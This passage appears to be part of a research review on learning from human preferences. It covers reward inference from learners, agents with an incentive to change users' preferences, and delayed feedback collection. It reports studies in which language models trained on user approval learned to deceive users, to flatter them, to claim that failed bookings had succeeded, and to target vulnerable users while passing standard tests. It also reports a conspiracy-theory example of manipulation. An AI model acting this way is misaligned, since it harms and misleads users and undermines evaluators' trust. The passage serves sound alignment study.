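For example, suppose an apple is worth 1 to people who prefer apples and −1 to people who prefer bananas, and the beginner values the untried action at 0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an apple lover repeats A 73% of the time and a banana lover 27%. An observer who initially considered both preferences equally likely would be 73% sure, after seeing the person repeat A, that the person prefers apples. But when the actions reliably produce different fruit, an experienced person's choices are more informative than a beginner's.

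Giles and Chan then ran simulations in larger environments:

- **An ambiguous environment.** They designed it so that an experienced person would behave identically under four different reward functions. The observer learned nothing from this person but could identify the true reward function by watching a learner, provided the learner's choices weren't too random.
- **A 5 × 5 grid.** There were 25 possible reward functions. The learner was more informative when people's choices were very noisy, and the experienced person when they were more consistent.
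- **Small random environments.** The learner's demonstrations were less informative one at a time, but not over the whole series.

The observer inferred the reward function poorly when it wrongly assumed that the person wasn't learning. In the grid, it initially gave the true reward function a probability of 4%, and this had barely risen after 181 demonstrations by a learner it took for an experienced person. It did about as badly when it mistook an experienced person for a learner.

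The observer didn't need an exact model of how the person learned. One parameter of the learning rule could range from 0 to 1. When its true value was 0.5, an observer who assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20%.

The earliest demonstrations misled the observer most, which supports the common approach of letting people practise before recording their answers. But all the demonstrators were simulated and followed simple learning rules. People may learn differently, and the study didn't test comparisons.

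### When changing the person pays

A person can learn about a task without changing their goals. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model an agent that can also change the person's goals. Their model includes the state of the world and the person's "cognitive state", which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change both. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so the same person can judge an action good in one cognitive state and bad in another.

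In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone returns him to his original state. Bob's reward for each action depends on his state when the system takes it:

| Bob's state | Leave him alone | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

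Suppose the system maximises the sum of the approval Bob gives at each moment. Over T rounds, leaving him alone earns 10T. Showing him conspiracy theories every time earns −100 in the first round and 100 in each later one. Over two rounds the totals are 20 and 0, so the system should leave him alone. Over three they are 30 and 100, and over ten they are 100 and 800. With three or more rounds, the best policy under this objective is to show Bob conspiracy theories, even though this turns him into someone he didn't want to become.

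The system could do this even if it predicted Bob's approval perfectly, so the problem differs from exploiting an inaccurate utility. Forgetting old preferences wouldn't help either, since the system would adopt Bob's new standards.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person who has two possible reward functions and can't return to the first after changing to the second. If the person can provide a higher average reward after the change than was possible before it, maximising approval over a long enough period favours making the change.

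Planning only one step ahead doesn't always prevent harmful influence. A system that considers only the next click will choose clickbait, which gets more approval at first but makes readers distrust later recommendations. A system that plans further ahead may avoid it. The direct update doesn't plan for future approval, so it doesn't favour motions that would change the owner, though the robot's motions could still do so by accident.

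### Language models trained on user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a language model learns from its users' approval. They repeatedly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model had already received safety training, but it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds:

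| Setting | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversations | To encourage drug use, violence or theft when the user wanted to hear it |
| Booking | To claim that a failed booking had succeeded, or to discourage the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | To leave out the dangers, so that more users took the risk |
| Political questions | To agree strongly with even extreme views |

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions. It gave them harmful encouragement and gave the others appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not distinguish this model from the original.

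Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding safety data had little effect in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in the booking setting, the trained model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of them, which is harder to detect.

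These experiments show that training on approval can teach a model to deceive and flatter, but they are weaker evidence that it will learn to change people's preferences. The advice setting comes closest to showing this, because simulated users who took the risk had a good experience and then rated the model's later messages more highly. The researchers built this reaction into the simulation and call it unrealistic, but they argue that a model could learn to target real users who reacted this way, even if there were only a few.

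In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. About one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions received a thumbs-up more often than average.

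A preference model trained to favour helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness didn't reliably discourage such responses either. This suggests that training on immediate approval could encourage these responses, but doesn't show that such training caused the conversations in the study. The researchers add that people may have a lasting wish to defer to an assistant.

Researchers also disagree about how much preference training contributes to sycophancy, language models' tendency to flatter and agree with users. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a possible mechanism. If raters favour answers that accept their premises, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and training then makes the language model agree more.

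*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds only limited support for this in three preference datasets. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but there were many ties. The largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) goes further, concluding that sycophancy arises mainly before preference training, when models learn from ordinary text and example answers. These findings are compatible with those of Williams and colleagues, whose simulated users were designed to reward harmful answers, because ordinary preference data may contain much weaker pressure to flatter.

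### Which preferences should count?

If an agent can change a person, the developer has to decide which version of the person should judge the result. Carroll and colleagues compare several answers using Bob and two other examples. Derek wants to be a poet but would be unhappy as one, and his assistant can push him into it. Diana is tired and doesn't want her digital trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she has exercised she is glad of the nudges. The table shows the best policy under each answer:

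| Whose judgement counts | Bob, originally not a conspiracy theorist | Derek | Diana, initially tired |
|---|---|---|---|
| The initial person | Leave alone | Push into poetry | Leave alone |
| The person at each moment | Show conspiracy theories | Leave alone | Nudge |
| The final person | Show conspiracy theories | Push into poetry | Nudge |
| Every possible version | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |

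Judging the system by a person's **initial preferences** seems safe because the system gains nothing by changing the person. But it can also keep people from changing. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will try to keep him that way. The developer could relearn his preferences regularly, but by then Bob might ask for more of the same. Derek's case also shows that satisfying someone's initial wishes can make them permanently unhappy.

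The argument for **current preferences** is that the person living through a moment should judge it. Bob's case is the main objection. A defender could reply that if becoming a conspiracy theorist is so bad, the original Bob should rate it far below −100. Carroll and colleagues answer that the new Bob could then raise his own ratings to compensate, and the two could keep countering each other this way. Adding up their ratings also assumes that both use the same scale, which many philosophers dispute.

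Judging outcomes by a person's **final preferences** has the benefit of hindsight. Carroll and colleagues see this as similar to the usual way of training language models, in which raters judge finished answers. But using final preferences gives the agent even more reason to change people, because the objections of their earlier selves no longer count. The agent gains by showing Bob conspiracy theories even in a single round, since Bob values this at 100 once his preferences have changed.

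One response is to use the preferences the person would have developed without the agent. This protects Bob, but the developer has to guess how he would have changed. It also gives the agent no credit for helping someone develop better preferences than they would have reached alone, and it still pushes Derek into poetry.

**Preferences endorsed on reflection** are perhaps the most attractive candidate. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed aiming for what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, among other conditions. But nobody can ask this idealised person what they want, and deciding what counts as good reflection requires a value judgement. An approximation might be good enough, but Carroll and colleagues know of no convincing method that would work at scale.

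The rule in the table's last row avoids the need to choose between versions of a person. The agent acts only if every version would like the result at least as much as the result of doing nothing. This prevents clear harm to any of them, but it can make the agent useless. For example, Diana's trainer would never nudge her.

Diana's example has the same rewards and transitions as Bob's, yet many people would still want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone. No formula that uses only the rewards and transitions can produce both answers. Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers must either accept very cautious agents or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help each other without a theory that settles such questions.

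### Asking again after the consequences

A practical step towards more reflective feedback is to ask people again once they have used an answer. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension for this called BITE. It works in three steps:

1. After a conversation about a topic such as travel or shopping, it asks the user to rate the chatbot's response.
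2. It looks for a later email on the same topic with similar wording, such as a booking confirmation.
3. It shows the user the original conversation and asks for a new rating. The user can also choose to share the relevant browsing history from the time in between.

Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations and obtained both ratings for 71 of them, on average 44 hours apart. Trust ratings changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of them (p = 0.045). Relevance ratings changed in 54 cases and fell in 36 of them, but this could be due to chance. In interviews, people said they discovered problems only after acting on an answer. One had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that it had been repealed.

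This is weak evidence that people's judgements become more critical with experience. All 29 changes in clarity were downward, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.068), probably because the test compared averages for each person and could detect little with only eight people. If the first ratings were near the top of the five-point scale, random variation would also push later ones down more often than up. The study had no comparison group that gave a second rating without a related email, so the changes could have come from being asked twice rather than from experience. One participant said the repeated questions had made them more critical of the chatbot's praise, so measuring people's judgements may also change them.

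Gebreegziabher and colleagues tested BITE only as a way to collect delayed ratings. It doesn't train a model or decide which rating is correct. A developer could train a model on the later ratings, which might discourage it from lying about a booking, since the user would eventually find out.

Later ratings would help less if the model had changed what the user believes. Sharma and colleagues found signs in about one in 2,000 conversations that users had adopted false beliefs Claude had confirmed, and some had acted on them. Most of these users still held the beliefs at the end of the conversation, so they might well have given Claude a good rating again two days later.
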